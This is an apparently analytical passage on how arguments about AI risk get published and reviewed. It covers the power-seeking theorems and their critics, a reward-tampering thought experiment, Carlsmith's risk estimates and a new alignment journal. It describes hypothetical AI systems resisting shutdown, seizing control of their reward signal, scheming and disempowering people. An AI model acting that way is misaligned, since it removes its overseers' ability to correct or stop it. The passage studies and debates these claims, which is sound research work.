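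A paper arguing that capable AI systems will resist being switched off could easily count as a position paper. Its authors would first have to get it into a journal, which can take a year, or a conference track such as the NeurIPS pilot, which accepted 8% of submissions. They could instead post it on a forum or in another archive. *Moderating principles* recommends Zenodo, which is open to all fields, and Stanford authors can use the Stanford Digital Repository. They might also add a small experiment so that the paper looks like ordinary research, even if its conclusion still depends on the same premises.

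A paper's absence from arXiv may therefore mean only that no venue has reviewed the argument yet. Its presence is also limited evidence, because the rule requires only one acceptance, however many venues rejected the paper first.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a further drawback. The numbers in this example are invented, but they fit the paper's formula. Suppose AI models are wrong about some question and 30% of papers repeat their answer. The other 70% come from careful researchers, who find the right answer 80% of the time. Correct papers then make up 56% of the total, and a summary that follows the majority will be right. If reviewers reject half of the papers that disagree with the AI's answer and accept all the others, 28 correct papers remain for every 44 wrong ones, and the summary will be wrong. Requiring review before a preprint is posted extends this filter to preprints,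 the one place that didn't have it.

The model could also support arXiv's rule. If most of the papers the rule keeps out were written by AI models and repeat what those models already produce, excluding them lowers the 30% and makes a correct majority more likely.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested arXiv's reasoning using papers posted up to 2025. They used an AI model to separate reviews (including position papers) from other papers, then ran two existing detectors of AI-written text. Based on titles and abstracts, one detector marked 43% of the computer science reviews from 2025 as AI-written, compared with 23% of other papers. So arXiv was right that the problem was worse among reviews. But there were only about 12,000 reviews that year and 141,000 other papers, so AI-written papers that weren't reviews outnumbered AI-written reviews by about six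 to one.

The rule also affects some subjects far more than others. Elazar and Antoniak classed 49% of papers in the Computers and Society category as reviews, compared with 2% in computer vision. Among papers with the topic label "Safety Research", the share was 60%. These figures suggest that the rule most affects fields where people mostly argue and synthesise. They don't show that arXiv now excludes 60% of AI safety papers, because the "Safety Research" label comes from a general index and needn't mean AI safety.

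The detectors measure whether AI wrote a text, not its quality. When Elazar and Antoniak checked the full text of papers whose abstracts looked AI-written, the detector flagged only 58% of them as AI-written, so many authors may have used AI only for the abstract. They also couldn't count the review and position papers that moderators had read and rejected, because arXiv didn't share data on rejected submissions. Those papers also take up moderators' time, which the rule was meant to save.

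## The power-seeking theorems: a correct proof and a disputed conclusion

An argument about AI is easier to publish and review if part of it can be turned into mathematics. The first section gave an informal argument that a capable AI system with almost any long-term goal will have a reason to resist shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021), which NeurIPS accepted, proves a theorem that looks a lot like this argument. Most of the later debate has been about what follows from the theorem, not whether the proof is correct.

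The informal argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that a few means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, are useful for many different goals. Stephen Omohundro set out a version of it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom did so in 2012. Turner and colleagues wanted a version precise enough to prove.

### A robot, an off switch and three rooms

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. Each process has a set of states and the actions available in each state. The current state and the chosen action alone determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much weight later rewards get. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy yields at least as much reward as any other.

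Imagine a robot that can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor leading to three rooms, A, B and C. Once it enters a room, it stays there. If only the long run counts, the optimal policy ends in the state with the highest reward.

The four possible endings can be assigned the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in 24 ways. Switching off is optimal in the six assignments where "off" gets the 4. Entering the corridor is optimal in the other 18, or 75%. If the corridor led to 99 rooms, entering it would be optimal in 99% of assignments.

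The proof depends on swapping rewards. If an assignment makes switching off optimal, exchanging the rewards of "off" and room A makes entering the corridor optimal. Each assignment that favours switching off therefore has a counterpart that favours the corridor, so assignments favouring "off" can never be in the majority.

The swap works only if the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, which is the "symmetry" the theorem requires. Relabelling some states must turn everything the agent could do in the smaller branch into something it could do in the larger one.

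"Most reward functions" also has an exact meaning. Turner and colleagues take a reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting reward functions favour each branch. They compare this to a vote that the larger branch always wins or ties.

They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

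power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable total from s − reward at s)

Here γ is the discount rate. Subtracting the reward at s excludes what the agent gets for its current state, and the fraction keeps the total bounded as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot's "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers, so entering it is "power-seeking".

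This does not follow from the definition of power. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes an environment in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 compared with 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. The theorem identifies conditions under which actions that lead to more power do tend to be optimal.

One consequence is that agents maximising their average reward tend to avoid any state they can never leave. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

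### What the proof leaves open

Getting from this theorem to "advanced AI will seek power over people" takes at least four more claims:

1. Trained AI systems behave roughly like optimal policies for the rewards used to train them.
2. Those rewards resemble a random pick from all the ways of shuffling them.
3. The real world has the required symmetry, with shutdown on the smaller side.
4. Seeking power in the paper's sense involves taking power away from people.

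A NeurIPS reviewer could doubt all four and still be right to recommend acceptance, because the paper doesn't claim to prove them. Turner and colleagues caution that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". They conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking policies disempower others.

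Acceptance at NeurIPS doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the proofs in full. They are in an appendix with more than 40 numbered definitions and results, and reviewers aren't required to read the appendix.

### Turner's change of mind

Turner has since become one of the harshest critics of how people use the theorems. In May 2023 he added a note to one of his posts about them, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He mainly objects to the first claim on the list. Real policies aren't optimal, and reward determines how training adjusts an AI system after each attempt. It isn't a goal that a developer places inside the system, and the finished system may not aim at it.

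*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) cites an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent also learned to collect keys, and in places with plenty of them it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. A theorem about optimal policies for the chest-opening reward wouldn't have predicted this. But the example isn't reassuring about safety, since the agent pursued something its designers had not asked for.

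Turner's 2024 post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* extends the criticism to a related argument about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share people's aims while planning to gain power. Some researchers argue that scheming is likely because so many possible goals would lead to it. Turner quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope at length against this counting argument and concludes that it provides roughly no evidence for scheming.

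Several readers defended reasoning from optimal policies in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. One pointed out that developers design reinforcement learning (training by reward) to push systems towards higher reward. The reader argued that if perfect training would make a system dangerous, it would be odd to count on imperfect training to make it safe but equally capable. They compared this to hoping that a rocket will reach the Moon because of errors in the equations rather than despite them.

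This is a good reply to anyone who thinks imperfect training is a safety measure, but it doesn't justify the prediction. Imperfect training could produce a system that seeks power for a different reason, or one that doesn't seek it at all.

Turner also limited his criticism to language models trained mostly on text, with a light round of human feedback. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own, which are now the more important kind. When a reader asked about training an AI for a very long time on tasks scored by their outcomes, he agreed that it could be "a very bad idea". Another commenter noted that developers had already started using reinforcement learning on models' step-by-step reasoning.

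*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the requirement that agents be optimal. A decision procedure is, roughly, retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Turner and Tadepalli show that retargetability is enough to produce a tendency towards power-seeking, even in some procedures that learn from experience and never become optimal. This repairs much of the first claim. But the result is still about what happens under most settings, and developers don't choose settings at random.

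### Who does the shuffling?

The theorem gives every shuffled version of a reward function equal weight, but *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges in a footnote that some versions are more likely than others in practice. Unequal weights can change the result. Suppose the robot's designers succeed in giving "off" the highest reward 90% of the time. The theorem is still true, but it no longer predicts what the robot will do, because switching off is optimal at least 90% of the time whether the corridor leads to three rooms or 99.

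Thorstad makes the same point about people. In his example, someone can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who prefers robbery. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, three-quarters of the possible assignments make some crime the best option. But the longer list doesn't make this person any more likely to commit a crime, because people's values come from upbringing and moral learning, not from shuffling numbers.

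Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is therefore about how well training works, which the theorem can't settle.

Thorstad thinks training on large amounts of varied data makes extreme mistakes unlikely. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence, because it shows that the model can recognise a bad plan in conversation, not that a much more capable system would avoid one when acting on its own. His stronger point is that the known examples of misdirected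 goals, such as the key collector, mostly involve simple systems and fall far short of catastrophe.

Treating an agent's goals as something like a random draw might be more reasonable in situations that training never covered, because designers have less influence there. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) extended the theorems in this direction by considering only goals that fit an agent's behaviour during training. If the agent never faced shutdown in training, two such goals can still lead to different behaviour when it does. Even then, the remaining goals are not necessarily equally likely.

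In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are selected at random, and asks how much that would prove. He uses decision theory, the study of rational choice, to work out what such an agent would tend to choose. He finds that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. He also finds some tendency to keep options open, in line with Turner and colleagues.

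However, a bias toward keeping options open may be small. An agent that keeps its options open 55% of the time has such a bias, as does one that keeps them open 99% of the time. By Thorstad's account, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. Even an agent that strongly prefers open options might then have a reason to leave people in charge of their own affairs.

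### How many states does "off" count as?

In the example, the corridor is favored because it leads to three endings and switching off leads to one, but those counts depend on how someone chose to describe the world. Thorstad suggests replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state, the agent might count a different sheep.

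If Dreamland has 12 such states and the corridor still leads to three rooms, there are 15 possible endings, and Dreamland contains the best one in 80% of assignments. The same theorem that implied the robot would tend to avoid shutdown now implies that it would tend to enter Dreamland.

Thorstad sees two possible replies. A defender could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make them harmless. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would realise the 12 states are practically the same and value them alike. The second reply is more plausible, but the rooms in the corridor might be practically the same too, so it gives up the idea that we can predict much about an agent's choices by counting states.

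A working AI system does seem to have more varied outcomes available to it than one that is switched off, which probably explains why the theorem is appealing. But calling those outcomes more varied requires a judgement about which differences matter to the agent, and that judgement is not part of the theorem.

The symmetry can also fail when the environment is random. Suppose that Pac-Man's ghosts move at random and that the "game over" screen shows where they were. By running into a ghost now, the player can reach one particular final screen with certainty. If the player survives, no strategy can guarantee any particular final screen, because the ghosts' positions depend on chance. The larger branch, in which the player survives, then doesn't contain an exact copy of the smaller one, so the theorem doesn't apply. Survival may still be better for most reward functions, but someone would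 have to show this another way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to satisfy, and hope for future work on branches that are almost similar.

### From more options to power over people

In everyday speech, power often means power over other people. In the theorem it means being well placed to achieve whatever one's goals are, and an agent could want that in order to save the whales. Thorstad separates three claims that people often merge:

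- Some means, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.
- They would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Very few people try to take over the world, partly, he thinks, because most people don't find the idea attractive. Arguments for catastrophic risk, including the well-known one by Joe Carlsmith that Thorstad targets, need the claim about permanent disempowerment, but the theorem mostly supports the claim about usefulness.

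Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the strong claim, which doesn't mean the claim is false. People also limit their ambitions because others can stop them, and that restraint might be weaker for a system far more capable than its overseers.

Other philosophers have questioned different parts of the informal argument. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, published in Philosophical Studies, Nathaniel Sharadin points out that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Sharadin considers two existing kinds of account, one based on raising the goal's probability, and doubts that either can support dangerous convergence. In the same journal, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its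 goals. This claim is in some tension with Gallow's second bias.

Some philosophers also defend the argument. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics, maintain that instrumental convergence suggests AI systems will seek power and self-preservation. They give this as one of several reasons to doubt that people will succeed in aligning very powerful AI. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) helps connect the theorem's abstract notion of power to more familiar ones. It argues that resources, information and improved thinking all clearly increase an agent's power to achieve its goals.

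The theorem gives some support to the worry about shutdown. If all we know about an agent is that it plans well, and that shutdown closes off nearly everything else it could do, we should expect it to avoid shutdown. But this is a starting point for someone who knows nothing about how the agent was trained. Developers know quite a lot about its training, and that knowledge could raise or lower their estimate of how likely the agent is to avoid shutdown.

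### What a proof checker certifies

A computer can check a proof more thoroughly than any reviewer. Mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, a language designed for this, and a program checks every step, including those in the appendix. It accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and from results already established.

AI models can now produce such proofs for major problems. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version was ready the next day. OpenAI published both versions on October 26 and discusses the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

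A proof with a false step has almost no chance of passing a check in Lean, so a successful check is very strong evidence that the deduction is valid. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the conjecture they meant, because a program can correctly check a proof of the wrong statement. For a question in pure mathematics, this possible mismatch is the only gap between the checked proof and the claim.

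A Lean proof of the power-seeking theorem would show only that Turner and colleagues are right about the shuffled rewards. Lean would also accept a correct proof about Dreamland, even though the two results suggest opposite things about whether AI systems will let people switch them off. A proof checker can rule out calculation mistakes, but it can't detect the other two kinds of flaw that Ord and colleagues found in safety arguments, bad models and mistaken theories.

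Suppose a reader is 98% sure of the theorem and gives each of the four further claims a 60% chance of being true if the previous ones are. These numbers are invented. The chance that the whole argument works is 0.98 × 0.6⁴, or about 12.7%. Making the theorem completely certain raises this to only 13.0%. Raising just one of the other claims from 60% to 80% would bring the original figure to 16.9%. (If the argument fails, AI systems might still seek power for some other reason.)

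Human reviewers are worse than the proof assistant Lean at checking deductions, but unlike Lean, they can ask whether the definitions make sense. A paper's acceptance doesn't show that they asked this, or that they were satisfied with the answer.

### A conditional argument in the news

Newspaper readers rarely see the assumptions. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* in AI Magazine, a peer-reviewed journal. The paper presents a conceptual argument with some formal notation and describes a different route to power from the one in Turner and colleagues' theorem.

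In one thought experiment, a box displays a number showing how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to an AI agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: its reward depends on the number on the box, or it depends on the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the best long-run plan is to take control of the camera and make sure nobody ever interferes. People would then be competing with the agent for resources it could use to protect its reward.

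The argument depends on several assumptions, including that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, does not start with a strong leaning towards the hypothesis its designers intended, and can beat people if winning is possible. Cohen and his co-authors discuss some approaches that might avoid the problem.

Vice covered the paper in September 2022 under a headline announcing that a Google DeepMind researcher had co-written a paper saying that AI will eliminate humanity. The article described AI Magazine as peer-reviewed. The strong wording had some basis in what Cohen had written on Twitter, that an existential catastrophe was not just possible but likely under the conditions the paper identified, but the headline left out those conditions.

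The reviewers could have found the reasoning from the assumptions good enough to publish while thinking that future AI systems would probably be built differently, so their approval doesn't show that they expected the assumptions to hold for those systems.

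## Carlsmith's report and the Alignment Journal: reviewing conceptual arguments in the open

When a journal accepts a conceptual argument, readers don't learn whether the reviewers believed its premises. Carlsmith wrote his long argument about AI risk as an employee of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety research. In 2021 the foundation invited reviewers to give a probability for each premise, then published the answers of the twelve who agreed to this.

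The argument is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the main target of Thorstad's criticism in the previous section.

### Six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They make plans and carry them out. They can also predict fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people. He calls such a system misaligned if, in situations it will actually meet, it would seek power in ways its designers did not intend.

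He gives each premise a probability of coming true by 2070, assuming that the earlier premises are true:

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to use (40%).
4. High-impact failures: some misaligned systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
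5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: the loss drastically reduces how good the future could be (95%).

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes to the same outcome that break one of the premises. Someone might build such a system out of curiosity, for example, without any strong incentive. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, but the note doesn't explain why.

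Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also doubts the whole exercise because visions of the future this specific are usually wrong, and because most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it.

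### The reviewers

*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith's page collecting the results, gives no selection criteria and describes the reviews only as coming from "various sources". Ten of the twelve reviewers are named. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Neel Nanda worked on AI safety, AI policy or forecasting. Nate Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had warned about AI catastrophe for years, while Leopold Aschenbrenner described himself as less steeped in the debate. The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

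Open Philanthropy first asked reviewers to summarise the argument in its form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which let Carlsmith check whether they had understood him before he answered their objections. Reviewers could email or call him with questions while they read, and he saw their answers on the form by default. He then wrote replies inside many of the reviews, so readers can follow those disputes point by point.

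These are the reviewers' probabilities, from the lowest overall figure to the highest:

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
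| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
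| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | >77% |

The computer scientist may have misread the final premise, which would explain the odd figure there.

The highest overall figure is almost four million times the lowest. The median is about 3% and the mean about 17%, so the choice of average changes the answer a lot. Neither average represents expert opinion in general, since nobody outside Open Philanthropy knows how it picked the reviewers.

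### Where they disagreed

The estimates for individual premises are more useful than the totals. Thorstad and Kokotajlo, for example, nearly agree on timelines (75% and 77%) and both give 98% for catastrophe, but Kokotajlo's figure is 750 times higher for alignment difficulty and 190 times higher for disempowerment. Multiplying each person's estimates together gives results that differ by a factor of about two million, and those two premises account for all but a factor of 14.

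Two reviewers can also reach the same overall estimate for different reasons. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner both estimate about half a percent, and both expect such systems later than Carlsmith does. Garfinkel also thinks it may be fairly easy to train systems that don't seek power. Aschenbrenner accepts Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty, but thinks people would probably stop misaligned systems before they took over. New evidence that alignment is hard should therefore worry Garfinkel much more than Aschenbrenner. If both had only voted to reject the paper, readers couldn't have known about this difference.

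Wallace's 2% is low mostly because he gives timelines only 10%. Replacing that with Carlsmith's 65% would raise his total to 11%, about twice Carlsmith's. More evidence has arrived since 2021 on timelines than on any other premise. A reader who now treats that premise as certain and keeps the other estimates would raise Carlsmith's original total to 8% and Wallace's to 17%, while Thorstad's would still be well under one in a million.

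### What Carlsmith conceded

Garfinkel pointed out that groups, not individuals, do most engineering. The International Space Station took thousands of people and many pieces of software, and AI systems might divide such work in the same way. The danger could then come from how people connect the systems rather than from how they trained any one of them. In that case, institutions would be a better comparison than human evolution, and keeping people involved at certain points might work better as a safeguard. Carlsmith called this an important and useful point but replied that developers could face both kinds of problem at once.

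Garfinkel also found "permanent disempowerment" vague and asked whether it would include a world run by computer emulations of human brains. Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether the emulations count as human and on how deliberately people handed over power. He accepted that some such worlds are edge cases for his definitions. Reviewers who interpreted the term differently may therefore have estimated the probabilities of different events.

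The report also influenced Garfinkel, who said that its discussion of why people might use AI systems they know to be misaligned had changed his mind more than any other part. It is useful to know which argument most influenced a sceptic, and an acceptance letter wouldn't include that information.

In his exchange with Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Carlsmith conceded less but identified where they disagreed. Aschenbrenner argued that the world already contains powerful agents with bad aims, and that competition keeps them in check. Carlsmith answered that competition among humans has not given chimpanzees any power. He then distinguished two ways people could keep up with misaligned AI. They could build equally capable aligned AI, or rely on other advantages, such as controlling the supply of computer chips. Carlsmith considers the second a temporary fix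 at best, while Aschenbrenner expects it to help a lot. Aschenbrenner said he could change his mind if he saw evidence that AI capabilities might jump very suddenly, or that many AI systems might deceive people in the same way for years.

Carlsmith and Kokotajlo argued about how soon such systems would arrive. Carlsmith had misread one of Kokotajlo's premises and corrected his reply. In the end, Carlsmith put the probability of arrival by 2030 at 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at 50%. Kokotajlo thought the remaining gap hardly mattered for practical decisions, but Carlsmith thought it could.

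Thorstad had asked for a positive argument that AI systems would seek power, beyond the fact that power is useful. Carlsmith has since acknowledged that his section on the challenge of alignment is more a list of difficulties than a direct argument that systems will be misaligned. He has also called the report "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the trade-offs an AI system would face when deciding whether to seek power. Thorstad was still unconvinced in 2026, though five years of debate had made the disagreement clearer.

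### Does multiplying premises give numbers that are too low?

Garfinkel was surprised when his probabilities for the premises multiplied to 0.4%, because he would have guessed a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's multiplied to about 44%, but he gave 65% overall because he distrusts the method.

People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the later ones. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, the world is probably handling AI badly, which should raise the probability of the later premises. People also avoid probabilities near 100%, so each extra premise lowers the final estimate. A commenter on the reviews observed that ten trivial premises, each given a cautious 99%, would lower an estimate by about a tenth.

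In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls the report clear and well-reasoned but its 5% estimate much too low. He objects to the direction of the argument because he thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. In an invented example, if survival depended on five things with a 70% chance each, the chance of survival would be only 17%. The same method of multiplying cautious numbers then makes catastrophe look likely.

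Carlsmith knew about this problem and tried versions with three premises, and versions that asked whether things would go well. All of them gave about the same answer, but he admits this is a weak check, since he had grown used to thinking in terms of his six premises. He also points out that forecasting the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to happen first. Reviewers' judgements of single premises are probably more trustworthy than the overall probability they get by multiplying them, because small biases accumulate.

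### The superforecasters

Most of the reviewers already had an interest in AI risk or in philosophy. Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team and updated their answers. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compares their medians from May 2023 with his original numbers:

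| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises together twice the probability that Carlsmith did, and the last three together about a fiftieth of his. They were therefore more worried than he was that people would build powerful AI and have trouble aligning it, but far less worried about what would happen next. Their forecasts don't support the criticism that such systems are science fiction.

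The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their own overall figure, so they had the same problem with multiplying probabilities as Garfinkel. They also gave an 80% chance that the systems Carlsmith describes would exist by 2070, but only a 40% chance that "artificial general intelligence" would. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith doubts that this explains so large a gap.

He lowered his own estimate somewhat in response, because he would have raised it if the superforecasters had been more worried than he was. But their written arguments did not persuade him, and he was unsure how much their record should count on questions about 2070. He also considers the last premise largely a matter of ethics, on which good forecasters have no special authority. That seems right, but the disagreement over that premise explains only a small part of the difference. If the superforecasters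 had given it 95% instead of 40%, the product of their probabilities would still be about a tenth of his.

### Review without a verdict

Carlsmith's report had been public since April 2021, so no reviewer could have stopped its publication. A weak report could also have received twelve reviews, so the fact that this one was reviewed is no evidence that it is right. Readers can learn only from what the reviewers wrote.

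Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, chose the reviewers and ran the review. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith wrote that the report was part of a foundation project but gave his personal views, not the foundation's. He also thanked Garfinkel and Soares for comments on earlier stages, so at least two reviewers had already helped with the work they were assessing.

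These ties don't seem to have produced flattering reviews. Seven of the twelve reviewers put the risk lower than Carlsmith did, and the foundation published an estimate of one in five million. But a reviewer who hopes for a grant, or who knows the author socially, may still soften a criticism that appears under their name. Both anonymous reviewers gave overall estimates below Carlsmith's, as one would expect if named reviewers were holding back, but two people are far too few to show it. Naming reviewers does help readers, who can look up what Soares or Thorstad has written elsewhere and judge how their general outlook might affect their numbers.

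### A journal for work that fits nowhere else

A new journal, the Alignment Journal, aims to combine this kind of openness with the power to reject papers. Its founders think every existing venue for alignment research falls short. In their view, traditional journals are slow, and their reviewers often don't know the field. Machine-learning conferences favour short-term gains in AI capabilities and rush their reviewers. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't count as formal publication. Online forums are fast, but only the most popular posts reliably get close attention from experts.

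The journal grew out of *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), a collection of nine papers from a 2024 conference on AI alignment with about 120 attendees. The conference's organisers were happy with the quality of the submissions but not with the review process, which took more than eight months. They had randomly assigned two papers to each submitting author, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise, and the organisers struggled to apply a consistent standard.

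For the 2025 conference, they aimed to finish within two months and offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. Payments came to about $850 per paper, including $100 for a reviewer who wrote a public summary. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply after the conference, perhaps because they were paid for the first report and not for the discussion.

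### Paid reviewers and a second abstract

The journal plans to pay more, typically $500 to $2,000 per review. One possible scale is $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for excellent work, with another $100 for each week the review is early. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600.

The founders warn that if reviewers are paid, they may quarrel over what counts as excellent, editors may favour their friends, and outsiders may suspect researchers of pocketing charitable money. Many government scientists and some foreign students can't accept payment, so the journal would let reviewers direct the money to a charity. The founders say they will change or scrap the payments if paying reviewers does more harm than good. There isn't yet evidence that paid reviewers find more errors, and the BMJ's experience with training its reviewers is a reason not to assume that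 they do.

The more original idea is the "reviewer abstract", a summary by a reviewer that will appear with each accepted paper alongside the authors' own. It explains the paper's strengths, weaknesses and assumptions, and who should read it. Reviewers are instructed to describe a weakness instead of just calling the paper weak.

Two reviews from the 2025 conference show how this could help. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann, reviewing a paper on decision theory, warned that its theorems rely on strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate. Another reviewer, Rif Saurous, wrote that it was unclear how far anyone should believe a particular mathematical model of AI progress. Reviewers elsewhere presumably have similar doubts about many papers they accept, but readers seldom learn of those doubts. If the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne had carried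 such an abstract, journalists would have had a list of the paper's conditions from someone other than its authors.

Authors who dislike the wording can't veto it, but they can withdraw the paper. The editors will try hard to find a compromise first, which could soften the strongest criticisms. The 2025 trial had very little conflict, perhaps because authors took criticism well or because reviewers were gentle.

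Reviewers will stay anonymous during review, but the journal will publish their names by default if it accepts the paper. It also plans to announce every paper that editors send out for review. Readers could then infer that a paper that never appeared had been rejected or withdrawn, which most journals keep private. The journal usually won't publish the reasons, because only accepted papers get a reviewer abstract.

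### "Precise enough to be wrong"

The Alignment Journal's launch announcement gives three main criteria. A paper must be correct, offer insight into how intelligent systems work, and be valuable enough to be the best thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The last two criteria mostly concern how interesting a paper is, so the journal, like NeurIPS, will reject some correct papers.

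The standard for correctness is unusually high. The paper's claims must be "worthy of belief" and its arguments "sound". Philosophers call an argument sound only if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. If this standard is taken literally, the journal would be certifying that the conclusion is true, which is the fourth item on the first section's list.

Carlsmith's report shows how hard that would be. Reviewers whose estimates range from 0.00002% to 77% can't all agree that his 5% is worthy of belief. They might agree on a more modest claim, such as that his six premises describe a coherent route to catastrophe and that he gives fair reasons for and against each. An honest editor would accept the paper only after the authors scaled down the claim. The journal's rule that serious caveats belong somewhere prominent, such as the abstract, would help.

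A conceptual argument must also be "precise enough to be wrong", and its significance must not depend on one particular model or dataset. Part of Carlsmith's argument is clearly precise enough, because misaligned AI either will or won't cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. "Much harder to build" is less precise, and Carlsmith says that his premises are not precise enough for a prediction market. The informal claim that an AI system with "almost any" long-term goal would resist shutdown is similarly imprecise until someone explains how to count goals.

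Editors will reject the following without review if there is no deeper theoretical or conceptual contribution:

- tests of what AI models can do or tend to do
- benchmarks and datasets
- training methods judged mainly by their performance
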